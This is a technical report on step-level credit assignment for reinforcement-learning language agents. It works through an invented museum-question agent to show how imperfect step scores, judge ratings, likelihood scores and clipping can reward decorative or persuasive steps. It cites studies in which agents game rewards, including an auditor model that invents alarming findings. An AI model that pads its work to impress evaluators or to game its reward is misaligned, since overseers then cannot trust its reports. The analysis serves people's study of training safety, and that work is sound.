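# Hindsight contribution scores for agent steps and the incentive to rationalize

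## Why training methods score the steps of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, running a program or opening a file, and use the results to choose what to do next. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training updates its weights to make the more successful behaviour more likely. In many agent tasks, the only dependable feedback comes at the end, when a checker compares the final answer with the correct one. The agent makes dozens of decisions before giving that answer, and only some of them affect whether it is correct.

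Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's decisions contributed to the outcome. A popular approach is to score each decision separately. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, covers 56 credit assignment methods for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 of them wholly or partly for agents. The scores feed back into training, so the agent learns to produce whatever scores well. If a score tracks the appearance of contribution rather than real contribution, training may produce steps that only look useful, or reasoning that justifies an answer reached by other means.

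### How a reward reaches a step

A step here is one decision by the agent together with its text, such as a search, a tool call, a note, or a stretch of reasoning. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps and observations, from the task to the final answer. The agent's policy is the probability it currently assigns to each possible next step in each situation. An outcome reward depends only on the final result and is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

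The policy gradient is the standard way to train a model from rewards. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces it to the direction to move the model's weights to make a step more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the step was.

change in weights ∝ (credit of the step) × ∇ log π(step | situation)

Here π is the policy, the term with ∇ is the direction, and the number in front is the step credit. Positive credit makes the step more likely the next time a similar situation comes up, negative credit makes it less likely, and zero credit has no effect. The formula doesn't include the reason a step received its credit, so a step with credit 0.3 for finding a crucial fact is reinforced as strongly as a step with credit 0.3 for sounding thorough.

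The standard score for a step is its advantage, which is the expected outcome after taking the step minus the expected outcome at that point under the agent's usual behaviour. Among the usual candidates, the advantage gives the least noisy updates if a trainer can compute it accurately. Lambert also notes that adding the same number to the credit of every option in a given situation does not change the average update, which matters later in this report. The options' probabilities have to sum to one, so a push that favours all of them equally cancels out.

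### The museum question

In an invented example, an agent is asked where a museum's founder was born. It may do a lookup, L, that returns the birthplace. It may then write a note, N, saying that the evidence confirms its answer.

Without L, the agent answers from memory and is right with probability 0.4. L raises that probability to 0.9 (the agent can still misread the page, for example). Writing N changes neither probability. The agent currently makes the lookup half the time, so its average success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

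The advantage of L is therefore 0.9 − 0.65 = 0.25, and the advantage of skipping it is 0.4 − 0.65 = −0.25. The advantage of N is 0 with or without a lookup, because the note doesn't change the chance of success, which is 0.9 after a lookup and 0.4 without one.

The advantage of L depends on what the agent usually does. If the agent made the lookup nine times in ten, its average chance of success would be 0.85 and the advantage of L would shrink to 0.05, because the agent would have less left to learn about the lookup. The lookup would still raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9. The advantage of N is 0 whatever the agent usually does.

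### One number for the whole trajectory

Nobody who trains a real agent knows these probabilities. The most common workaround is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how well an attempt is going at each point. GRPO doesn't use a second model. Instead, the trainer samples a group of attempts at the same question (64 in the original experiments), scores each one, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt receives that attempt's resulting number as its credit.

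In the museum example, if the group is large and we leave out the division, which only rescales the scores, a successful trajectory gets 1 − 0.65 = +0.35 and a failed one gets 0 − 0.65 = −0.65. If the agent made the lookup, wrote the note and answered correctly, L and N each get +0.35. If it did the same things but answered incorrectly, both get −0.65, and the update makes the agent less likely to make the lookup, even though the lookup was good.

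Averaged over many trajectories, uniform credit gives the agent no reason to write N. The average credit of L is 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.25, which is exactly its advantage. The average credit of N after a lookup is also 0.25, all of it due to L. But leaving out the note after a lookup also gets 0.25 on average, so the updates toward writing it and toward omitting it cancel.

The trouble is how many trajectories it takes to get near the average. Suppose that in a group of eight the agent makes the lookup four times, and writes the note in two of those four. In about 16% of such groups the two trajectories with the note will do better than the two without it, by luck alone, and the update will favour the note. (In another 16% it will disfavour it.)

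*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points to a related weakness. The group average reflects the agent's chance of success at the start of the task, but GRPO keeps comparing results with it after that chance has changed. Once L has returned the birthplace, the agent's chance is already 0.9, yet GRPO still compares the result with 0.65. If it used 0.9 instead, the note N would get +0.1 after a success and −0.9 after a failure. The average credit would be 0, and the average squared credit, which determines how noisy the update for N is, would fall from 0.1525 to 0.09.

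The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the complaint more bluntly in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a model may go down several wrong alleys before it reaches the right answer, and training then reinforces every one of them. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" and described it as noise. "Noise" is accurate because uniform credit does not systematically favor wrong alleys, but training needs a great many attempts to tell them apart from the right ones.

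Long tasks make this worse. According to Zhang, agent trajectories commonly run from 10 to more than 100 turns (a turn is one model response plus whatever the environment returns), and in one reported software engineering set-up the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a bad tool call on the third turn makes the task fail, dozens of good later steps get the same penalty. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal for a single action, relative to the noise, is about a hundred times weaker in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one. The exact factor surely depends on how the steps share responsibility for the result, but it is hard to dispute that the signal is weaker in longer tasks. Noise alone can leave useless steps in place. Zhang describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained with uniform credit settle into repetitive behaviour because the updates are too noisy to separate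 productive actions from redundant ones.

Developers of released models describe the same difficulty. MiniMax's *Forge*, which describes how the company trained its M2.5 model, reports that a single outcome can depend on thousands of actions across a context of up to 200,000 tokens. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific agent model, adds that a session can succeed despite malformed outputs, repeated tool calls and unnecessary recovery attempts, and that assigning credit based only on the outcome can reinforce these behaviors.

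### Giving each step its own score

The obvious remedy is to replace the single number with one per step, or to add a step-level correction to it. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, already included a variant in which a separate model scored each step of a solution. *DRACO* (2026), a method for long agent tasks, keeps GRPO's reward and its comparison within the group, and changes only the multiplier applied to each step's tokens.

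Some of these corrections are mechanical. For M2.5, MiniMax penalized specific errors in calling tools and the mixing of languages. *Intern-S2-Preview* describes a weight between −1 and 1 that can suppress or reverse a message's positive credit when the message contains, for example, an invalid tool name. It is hard to object to either. Other corrections need a judgement about substance. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the report on a small agent model, describes rubrics that grade each turn partly on how much information it adds towards completing the task. A program can check whether a tool name exists. Whether a turn moved the task forward is a different sort of question, and there are four main ways of trying to answer it:

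- Likelihood in hindsight: after the run, the trainer uses a model's own probabilities to measure how well a step fits the known outcome or the right answer.
- A judge's reading: a language model reads the trajectory, sometimes with the right answer beside it, and grades the steps.
- Counterfactual credit: the trainer removes or replaces a step and compares the outcomes, in the most thorough version by restoring the earlier situation and running the agent to the end again.
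- Shapley division: the trainer treats the steps as players in a team and gives each one its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.

### Correct, plausible and useful

All four produce a number called the step's contribution. Zhang warns against conflating how plausible a step is, how well it predicts success, how much information it adds, and how much it causes success. For the museum agent, it is enough to distinguish three properties: whether a step is correct (true or properly carried out), whether it looks useful to a reader of the trajectory, and whether it changes the chance of a right answer. A step can have any of these properties without the others.

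| Step of the museum agent | Correct? | Looks useful? | Changes the chance of success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup L, which returns the birthplace | yes | yes | yes |
| Note N after the lookup | yes | yes | no |
| Note N with no lookup before it | no, there is no evidence to confirm anything | yes, unless the reader checks | no |
| Lookup of the museum's opening hours | yes | no | no |
| Misspelt search that happens to bring up the founder's biography | no | no | yes |

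A decorative step looks useful for the answer but does not change the chance of getting it right. N is decorative in both of its rows. Decorative steps are hard to catch partly because they need not contain anything false. A checker that verifies every statement in the trajectory would pass the note after the lookup.

In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) roughly measured how often steps that look useful are useful. They gave a language model a successful trajectory and failed attempts at the same task, and had it pick the short segment that seemed to have made the difference. To test the pick, they restored the situation just before the segment and just after it, ran the agent to the end eight times from each point, and compared the success rates. On search questions, the picked segments had a positive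 measured effect 58.5% to 72.4% of the time, depending on the judge model, compared with 19.5% for segments picked at random.

So a judge's sense of what mattered is very useful, but it is wrong fairly often. Roughly three to four in ten of the segments that looked pivotal showed no measurable benefit. These rates are imprecise because, with only eight runs on each side, chance can make a useless segment look helpful or hide a small benefit. The agent in this test gained nothing by impressing the judge, because the judge only chose which segments to test and the fresh runs determined the credit. An agent whose credit came directly from the judge's opinion could gain by impressing it.

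Step scores can also make training worse. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents trained to edit video on four types of task. Plain GRPO with outcome rewards raised their overall score from 0.284 to 0.413, which shows that uniform credit works despite being noisy. Adding step-level rewards at a fixed weight gave lower scores than plain GRPO on three of the four task types. Fading out the step-level rewards during training gave the best overall score, 0.447. The paper links the decline in task completion to reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing more of what the score was meant to measure.

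The museum agent has an easy opportunity of this kind. The note takes almost no effort to write, looks diligent, and doesn't affect the answer. Under uniform credit, training on average neither encourages nor discourages writing it. Once a separate score determines the note's credit, will training teach the agent to write N?

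## When a step score creates an incentive to look useful

In training, the museum agent will learn to write the note if writing it scores higher, on average, than leaving it out. The absolute size of the score doesn't matter, and this can happen even if the score is accurate for nearly every step.

### Splitting the credit of a step

Let h be the history, meaning everything in the trajectory up to a decision, and let a be the step the agent takes there. If we average the step's credit over everything that might happen afterwards, we can write the result as a sum:

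expected credit(h, a) = A(h, a) + b(h) + e(h, a)

A is the step's advantage. The term b depends only on the history, so it is the same for every option at a given point. The remainder, e, is the credit error. Moving a constant from b to e changes nothing, so only differences in credit error between options at the same point are meaningful. For convenience, we set the credit error of leaving out the note N to 0, so e is the undeserved extra credit for writing it.

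The history term therefore cancels out of the average update, as Lambert notes. In symbols, its contribution at history h, summed over the options, is

Σ π(a | h) · b(h) · ∇ log π(a | h) = b(h) · Σ ∇π(a | h) = b(h) · ∇(1) = 0

The first equality holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* that the history term also cancels for agents that take many steps, and show that a reference value that also depends on the chosen step adds a term to the gradient. They caution that the result holds on average for the policy that collected the data, and doesn't guarantee that any particular update helps.

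With e in place of b, the sum becomes Σ e(h, a) · ∇π(a | h), which generally isn't zero. This is the policy gradient for an agent that receives a reward of e(h, a) for taking the step. So a trainer who uses an imperfect score is, on average, training on the outcome plus a second reward that nobody chose. Unless the trainer also adds later scores to the credit of earlier steps, this second reward affects only the step that receives it. The credit error of N changes the probability of N, but doesn't teach the agent to seek out situations where notes score well.

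A score is manipulable at any point where the agent's options have different credit errors, because the agent can then raise its credit without raising its chance of success. Between two options, the average update favours the worse one whenever its credit error exceeds the other's by more than its advantage falls short. Skipping the lookup L has an advantage of −0.25, against +0.25 for doing it, so training would favour skipping only if its credit error were more than 0.5 higher. Writing N has no shortfall in advantage, so any positive credit error is enough for training to favour it.

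Overall accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show what the score gives the agent an incentive to do. If a score is 0.3 too high for every option at a point, it is very inaccurate, but the error has no effect on the average update. A score that is exact for lookups and 0.02 too high for notes would train the agent to write notes, even though it would do very well in most accuracy tests.

Credit error is sometimes deliberate. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalize agents for breaking rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds, such as a ban on phoning people outside business hours, so under the definition above the whole penalty is credit error. In a test on command-line tasks, the penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while the success rate didn't change beyond noise (about 10% with the penalty and 12% without, for a small model that rarely solved these tasks). A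 program detects the violations, so an agent raises its score by obeying the rules. But an agent can also obey them by doing nothing, and when Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run.

### How fast the note spreads

Suppose a single parameter θ controls the note, so that the agent writes it with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The gradient of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p. Writing the note has expected credit b + e and leaving it out has expected credit b, because both have an advantage of 0. With learning rate r, the expected change in θ per update is

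Δθ = r · [p(1 − p)(b + e) − (1 − p)p · b] = r · e · p(1 − p)

If e = 0, this is 0 for every p. The probability will still move up and down by chance, but it won't drift in either direction.

If e is positive, p rises. For small updates, covering a small distance dθ takes dθ / (r · e · p(1 − p)) updates. The parameter θ is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + odds + 1/odds. Going from a probability of 10% to 90% takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, so adding up the small distances gives

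updates = [2 ln 81 + (9 − 1/9) + (9 − 1/9)] / (r · e) ≈ 26.6 / (r · e)

With r = 1, a credit error of 0.1 takes the note from 10% to 90% in about 266 updates. A credit error of 0.01 takes about 2,660, ten times as long, but the note still ends up in nearly every trajectory. The note can spread even if it does some harm. If writing it distracted the agent and lowered the chance of success by 0.02, the formula would hold with e − 0.02 in place of e, so any credit error above 0.02 would make the note more common and the agent worse.

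The factor p(1 − p) makes a rare step spread slowly at first, since training can only reinforce what the agent tries. Going from 1% to 10% takes about 95/(r · e) updates, more than three times as many as going from 10% to 90%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* discusses "rich-get-richer dynamics" of this sort. Reinforcement learning skips this slow phase if it starts from a model that already tends to write confirming notes.

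A real policy has billions of parameters, so 26.6 is not a forecast. But the equation's form does appear in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to predict which behaviours become more common in training. Under GRPO, the report says, a behaviour gains weight in each batch in proportion to its frequency p times its average advantage. Suppose the behaviour's reward is g group standard deviations above the alternatives. The group average includes the behaviour's own share, so its average advantage is g(1 − p), and the gain is proportional to g · p(1 − p), which is the drift equation with g in place of e.

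The Beam developers found that combining each behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning with its reward advantage improved their predictions of how the behaviour would change. They compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs. The developers were deliberately rewarding these behaviours, so the result supports the equation but doesn't show how large credit errors usually are.

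Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures behind such changes quantitatively, and the team tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result, in which enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

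If this carries over to notes, it is bad news. Looking up a founder's birthplace helps with questions about founders, but a note saying that the evidence confirms the answer fits almost any task and can earn credit wherever the trainer uses the same kind of score. With fifty types of task in equal shares, a skill specific to one type gets a fiftieth of the relevant updates, while the note could get all of them. This is a substantial extrapolation, since a general strategy of seeking reward is much broader than a verbal habit, but the updates are divided in the same way.

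### Where the credit error comes from

The simplest case is a step whose own text raises its score. If a rubric gives a point to every turn that refers to evidence, N gets the point by referring to evidence, regardless of the outcome. A second such note would get another point unless the rubric had a cap.

A step can also receive credit because it tends to occur in trajectories that succeed for other reasons. Say the museum agent makes the lookup half the time, and writes N in 80% of trajectories with a lookup and 20% of those without. Trajectories with the note then succeed 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), and trajectories without it succeed 50% of the time. A scoring model that learned from these records how steps correlate with success could credit N with the difference of 0.3, even though L causes all of it. Comparing only trajectories with the same history would fix this, because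 after a lookup the agent succeeds 90% of the time with or without the note.

Matching the histories isn't always possible from the text alone. Zhang proves that text histories, steps and outcomes aren't always enough to determine even whether a step's contribution is positive or negative. Suppose a search tool is out of date half the time, nothing in the log shows when, and the agent happens to refresh the tool exactly when it is out of date. Every run succeeds. One possibility is that refreshing is always safe and an outdated tool always makes the run fail, so refreshing raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points on average. Another is that an outdated tool is harmless but refreshing an up-to-date one breaks it, so refreshing lowers the chance by the same amount. The logs are identical in both cases, so analyzing them can't show which is true.

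A step can also be persuasive, meaning that its wording changes an evaluator's verdict on the rest of the work. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards, one for how concerning the findings were and one that was pass or fail on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or narrating conclusions it hadn't established, which is roughly what N does when there was no lookup.

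Those rewards applied to whole investigations, so the case is evidence that persuasion can earn reward, but it doesn't measure how much persuasion earns per step. To fix the problem, Rosu and Wang had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and they included some targets with nothing to find. They report that the comparisons were harder to exploit and that the harmless targets were necessary to keep false alarms rare. An alarming conclusion about a harmless target is wrong, so raising an alarm no longer earns credit on every target.

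Unlike collecting points on a rubric, persuasion can also raise the credit given to other steps. A judge that reads "the evidence confirms this" in a note may give the search and the final answer higher grades. If the same judge decides whether the task succeeded, even a perfect comparison of outcomes with and without the note would credit the note, because it raises the measured success rate.

This can happen without the agent intending anything. The agent writes the note in some trajectories and omits it in others. Trajectories with the note get slightly more credit, so the update makes the note slightly more likely. An agent that reasons about how it will be scored might find such steps sooner, but training will make them more common either way.

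### Added scores that leave the best policy unchanged

Some added scores provably create no incentive, even when they are inaccurate. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the classic condition in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The trainer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every situation, and rewards each step by the change in potential. Without discounting of later rewards, the bonus is

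bonus = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

The intermediate potentials cancel over a whole trajectory, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is 0 at the end of every trajectory, the total bonus is −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a bonus of any other form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

Suppose the potential is an evaluator's confidence in the museum agent's answer, and the note N raises it from 0.6 to 0.8. The agent earns +0.2 for the note. When the episode ends and the potential drops to 0, the agent loses 0.8 with the note and 0.6 without it. The total from the decision onward is −0.6 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by misleading the evaluator with the note.

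This works only if the trainer credits the note with everything that follows it, including the loss at the end. If the trainer instead credits each step with its own bonus alone, which is a natural way to use a step-level score, the note keeps its +0.2. The loss is credited to the final answer, where it is the same for every possible answer and so drops out as a history term. The credit error of N is then 0.2, and with r = 1 the note goes from 10% to 90% in about 133 updates. Crediting a step with its own bonus is safe if Φ is the agent's true chance of success, because the average rise in Φ is then exactly the advantage, but a trainer who knew that chance would have no credit assignment problem to solve.

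Dividing a fixed total among the steps has the same weakness if each step is credited only with its own share. A trainer may split the outcome reward so that the shares always add up to it, as Shapley division does. Crediting each step with the sum of all the shares creates no new incentive, because that sum is the outcome reward. Crediting it with the sum of the shares from that step onward doesn't either, provided the earlier shares were settled before the step. But suppose each step gets only its own share, and a correct answer earns L the full point when there is no note, or 0.7 for L and 0.3 for N when there is one. After a lookup, the note's average credit is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, all of it taken from L, the step that helped.

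Ordinary adjustments to the numbers can also break the guarantee. For example, if only positive credit is kept, the agent gains credit when the potential rises and loses none when it falls. The museum agent could then write a doubt that lowers the evaluator's confidence from 0.8 to 0.6 without penalty, write a note that resolves the doubt for +0.2, and repeat. In a well-known case from the 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

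Clipping, which caps the size of credits, is a milder version of removing negative credit. For example, a step that gets +0.1 nine times in ten and −0.9 otherwise has an average credit of 0. Capping credits at ±0.5 raises that average to +0.04, and removing all negative credit raises it to +0.09. A step that always gets 0 stays at 0, so it now scores lower than the first step even though their original averages were equal. If every option at that point had the same spread of credits, clipping would shift them all equally and the shifts would cancel, so clipping causes trouble mainly where the options differ in how often they fail badly.

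Normalizing within a group can go wrong in two ways. First, it can make a trajectory's total score depend on its length. The step-scoring variant in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average step score from each step's score, then credits each step with the sum of the adjusted scores from that step onward. Suppose the potential starts at 0.4 and ends at 0, and trajectories average four steps. The average bonus per step is −0.1, so subtracting it adds 0.1 to every step. An extra note that leaves the potential unchanged therefore adds 0.1 to the total.

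The other problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Li and Shi point out that when every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, the outcome reward doesn't vary, and the whole update comes from the step score. They count this as a benefit because the agent would otherwise learn nothing from such groups. It is a benefit when the score comes from rules that a program can check, but it is dangerous when the score has a credit error. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are right and four of them contain a note worth a bonus of β. The standard deviation is β/2, so after normalization the attempts with the note get +1 and the others get −1, whether β is 0.5 or 0.001. Once the museum agent always makes the lookup, about 43% of groups of eight will contain only right answers, and in those groups a bonus that the trainer set low as a precaution has the same effect as a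 large one.

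## Scores computed from likelihoods once the outcome is known

When a run is over, the trainer knows whether the agent succeeded and often has the right answer. Likelihood scores combine this information with the probabilities a language model assigns to text to measure what a step contributed. They take little compute because the model only has to process existing text and the agent doesn't have to run again.

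A trainer can score a step by how likely it was, given the outcome, or by how much it raised the model's probability of the right answer. Neither score, if computed exactly, gives the museum agent a reason to write its note N. In practice, trainers approximate these scores and adjust them to keep training stable, and some of the approximations and adjustments do reward the note.

### How likely the step was, given the outcome

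In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing two probabilities. The first, π, is the probability that the agent takes the step at a given point. The second, the hindsight probability h (not the history h of the previous section), is the share of successful trajectories through that point in which the agent took the step there.

Bayes' rule links the two. Both sides of this equation are the probability that the agent takes the step and then succeeds:

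h × P(success) = π × P(success | step)

Rearranging gives

h / π = P(success | step) / P(success)

If a step is more common among the successes than overall, the chance of success is higher after the step than before it. The ratio of the step's frequency among successes to its overall frequency is Q/V, where Q is the chance of success after the step and V is the chance before it.

The museum agent makes the lookup L in 50% of all trajectories and in 69% of the successful ones (0.45 out of 0.65). The ratio for L is therefore 0.9/0.65, or about 1.38, and the ratio for skipping it is 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. For N the ratio is 1 both after a lookup (0.9/0.9) and without one (0.4/0.4). The agent writes more notes after lookups, but this doesn't affect the ratio for N because it only compares trajectories with the same history.

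Harutyunyan and colleagues turn the ratio into credit in two ways. In the simpler one, the step that the agent took gets 1 − π/h after a success and 0 after a failure. L gets +0.28 after a success, so its average credit over successes and failures is 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.25, which equals its advantage. Skipping L gets −0.625 after a success and averages −0.25. N gets 0 in every trajectory, so this method also removes the noise of uniform credit. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes that the method doesn't update actions that have no effect.

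Exact hindsight would solve the problem of the note, but it requires knowing h. Harutyunyan and colleagues estimated h by training a separate model to predict the agent's action from the outcome, and tested it on three small tasks, such as a chain of states with a shortcut to the goal. For a language agent, h is much harder to estimate because a step can be any text and the agent rarely writes the same text twice.

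### HCAPO

Tan and colleagues adapted the idea to language agents without training a second model. Their method, HCAPO, shows the successful outcome to the agent's own model and uses the probabilities that the model then assigns to the steps. It works like this:

1. The agent makes a group of attempts at a task, eight in the main experiments.
2. The trainer adds the successful final state to the prompt of each step and runs the model over the text that the agent wrote there. The score is the average log-probability per token, divided by 5 and exponentiated. Dividing by 5 pulls the scores closer together.
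3. The trainer divides each score by the average score in the trajectory, then raises anything below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers anything above 1.2 to 1.2.
4. The trainer multiplies the result by the outcome reward, discounted by 5% for each remaining step. All steps of a failed trajectory get 0.
5. The trainer subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a step of a successful trajectory now has a negative score, a "do-no-harm" mask changes it to 0.
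6. The trainer adds the result to the usual GRPO credit.

The extra pass takes about 8.3% of the training time. Tan and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded more often with their method than with GRPO. Its success rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, where the agent shops for a product that matches a request, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

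The WebShop gain is doubtful. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO figures from the paper on GiGPO, an earlier method that compares steps taken from the same state. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) lists other published GRPO results for the same model, of 75.0% on WebShop and 83.3% on ALFWorld. HCAPO scores slightly below the first and about 8 points above the second. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, GiGPO reached 72.8% on WebShop and 90.8% on ALFWorld, so HCAPO leads it by a point or less on each.

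Some evidence suggests that HCAPO does not fill trajectories with useless steps. On WebShop, its agents needed about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Part of this difference may come from the discount, since each additional step reduces the return of every earlier step by 5%. Tan and colleagues also report that the share of redundant steps fell during training, but they define a redundant step as one with a low hindsight score. Training on the score should reduce that share whether or not the score identifies redundant steps accurately.

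### Where the prompted score departs from the exact ratio

The exact h measures how often the agent takes a step in its own successful runs, while HCAPO's substitute measures how likely the model is to write that step after seeing how the run should end. The two can differ considerably for text that repeats the answer.

Suppose that after a lookup the agent names the birthplace in its note 30% of the time, whether the answer that follows is right or wrong, so the exact ratio for such a note is 1. Once the birthplace is in the prompt, the probability of naming it may rise from 0.3 to 0.9. If the note has ten tokens and the other nine are as likely as before, its score rises by about 2% after averaging and dividing by 5. The score of a four-token note rises by about 6%. These increases are small, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify them.

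This is less of a worry on WebShop. A click on a product becomes more likely once the model is shown that the agent bought it, but the click did lead to the purchase. In question answering, a note can repeat the answer without having helped to find it. HCAPO also did well on question answering, averaging 48.3% over seven sets of questions against 47.2% for GiGPO. But Tan and colleagues give trajectory lengths only for WebShop, so it's hard to tell whether the question-answering agents learned to write more notes.

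A second departure is that HCAPO omits π, the step's ordinary probability. Tan and colleagues argue that the average score in the trajectory can replace it, because a step's ordinary probability is the average of its hindsight probabilities over all possible outcomes. But HCAPO averages over many different steps with one outcome, not over many outcomes for one step, and it gives high scores to routine text that was already likely before the outcome was known.

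Suppose that with the outcome in the prompt, the average token has probability 0.5 in the lookup (there are many ways to phrase a search), 0.9 in the note and 0.95 in the final answer. After step 3, the weights are 0.92 for the lookup, 1.03 for the note and 1.05 for the answer. These weights wrongly rank the note above the lookup, since the exact ratio is 1.38 for the lookup and 1 for the note. Without the note, the lookup's weight would have been 0.94, because predictable text raises the average that the lookup is compared with.

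Tan and colleagues saw a similar error on ALFWorld. The model readily credited the final cleaning of an object, but sometimes gave low scores to necessary earlier steps, such as walking to the right place or opening a container. Averaging each step's credit with that of the next step raised the success rate from 91.4% to 96.9%.

The do-no-harm mask also protects useful steps with low scores, but it creates the one-sided credit problem described in the previous section. A note whose corrections average 0 can have a positive average after masking. A redundant step in a successful trajectory also keeps its full GRPO credit and can only fall behind steps that get a bonus. If all eight attempts succeed, only these one-sided corrections are left.

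There is also a mistake in how HCAPO applies the ratio. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that multiplying the reward by h/π gives Q if one averages over all trajectories from that point, whichever step they began with. For L this is 0.65 × 1.38 = 0.9, as it should be. HCAPO multiplies only the rewards of trajectories in which the agent took the step. Those succeed with probability Q, and the multiplier is Q/V, so even with a perfect ratio the average is

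Q × Q/V = Q²/V

This comes to 1.25 for L and 0.25 for skipping it, a difference of 1.0 instead of the true 0.5. The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 reduce the difference to 0.76. Squaring still keeps the options in the right order, and after a lookup N gets 0.9²/0.9 = 0.9, the same as an alternative that leaves the chance of success at 0.9. The mistake therefore exaggerates the value of good steps but gives the agent no reason to write a note that doesn't change the chance of success.

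How much these errors matter in practice is an empirical question. Researchers have checked HCAPO-style scores by replaying steps (see "Do the scores find the steps that mattered?").

### Putting the denominator back

Chakrabarti and Indurthi's method, RELACE, restores the missing π. The trainer scores each step twice, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that contains the outcome, and divides one score by the other. If the note's tokens have an average probability of 0.9 both times, the ratio is 1, so routine text no longer gets a higher score just for being predictable. Like HCAPO, RELACE then divides by the trajectory's average, limits the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2, and masks negative corrections in successful trajectories. It also compares steps only with steps from matching situations, as GiGPO does.

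On WebShop, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE succeeded 79.4% of the time. A variant that used only the score with the outcome reached 75.8%, which supports restoring the denominator, though RELACE's results varied by about 2.7 points between runs. GiGPO reached 73.8%, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the two methods used different discount factors. A reward five steps away counted for 8% of its value under RELACE's factor of 0.6 and 77% under GiGPO's factor of 0.95.

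Dividing by the original score doesn't prevent the answer from leaking into the note's score, because only one of the two prompts contains the outcome. The prompts differ in more than the outcome. The ALFWorld agent's original prompt contains a task, such as cooling a potato and putting it on the dining table, which the hindsight prompt replaces with an instruction to reach the exact final observation.

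RELACE's training records suggest that this matters a lot. Over the first 50 updates on WebShop, the agent's steps had an average score of about 0.92 with the original prompt and 0.28 with the hindsight prompt. Exact hindsight probabilities could hardly produce such a drop, because learning the outcome can make an individual step less likely but can't make the steps the agent took less likely on average. (The average of log(h/π) is the mutual information between step and outcome, which is never negative.) Averaging per token loosens this rule a little, but probably not enough to explain the drop. Dividing by the trajectory's average then hides the drop, because it keeps only the differences between steps.

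The hindsight score rose to about 0.69 over the last 50 of 200 updates, while the original score was again about 0.92. Chakrabarti and Indurthi take this as a sign that the later steps fit the outcome better. The rise may also mean that the agent learned to write text that the hindsight prompt makes likely, since the score rewards such text. They say the weights themselves represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

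*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses likelihoods more cautiously. It uses the same ratio, Q/V, but estimates it from the change in the model's log-probability of the right answer over a turn. The estimate mainly determines where to explore. When a turn lowers the probability of the right answer, the trainer goes back to the point before it, samples alternative turns, picks one, favoring those with high scores, and runs the agent to the end from there. The runs form a tree, with a checked outcome at the end of each branch.

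Credit then flows backwards from those outcomes. A turn's credit is a weighted average of the credit of the turns that follow it, with weights inversely proportional to their scores, because the trainer was more likely to explore turns with high scores. If a continuation that scores 0.5 fails and one that scores 1.5 succeeds, the failure gets three quarters of the weight. The museum agent can't raise the note's credit by making the right answer look more likely, since that credit comes from how the runs after the note ended. The note's score only changes how much those runs count towards the credit of the step before the note.

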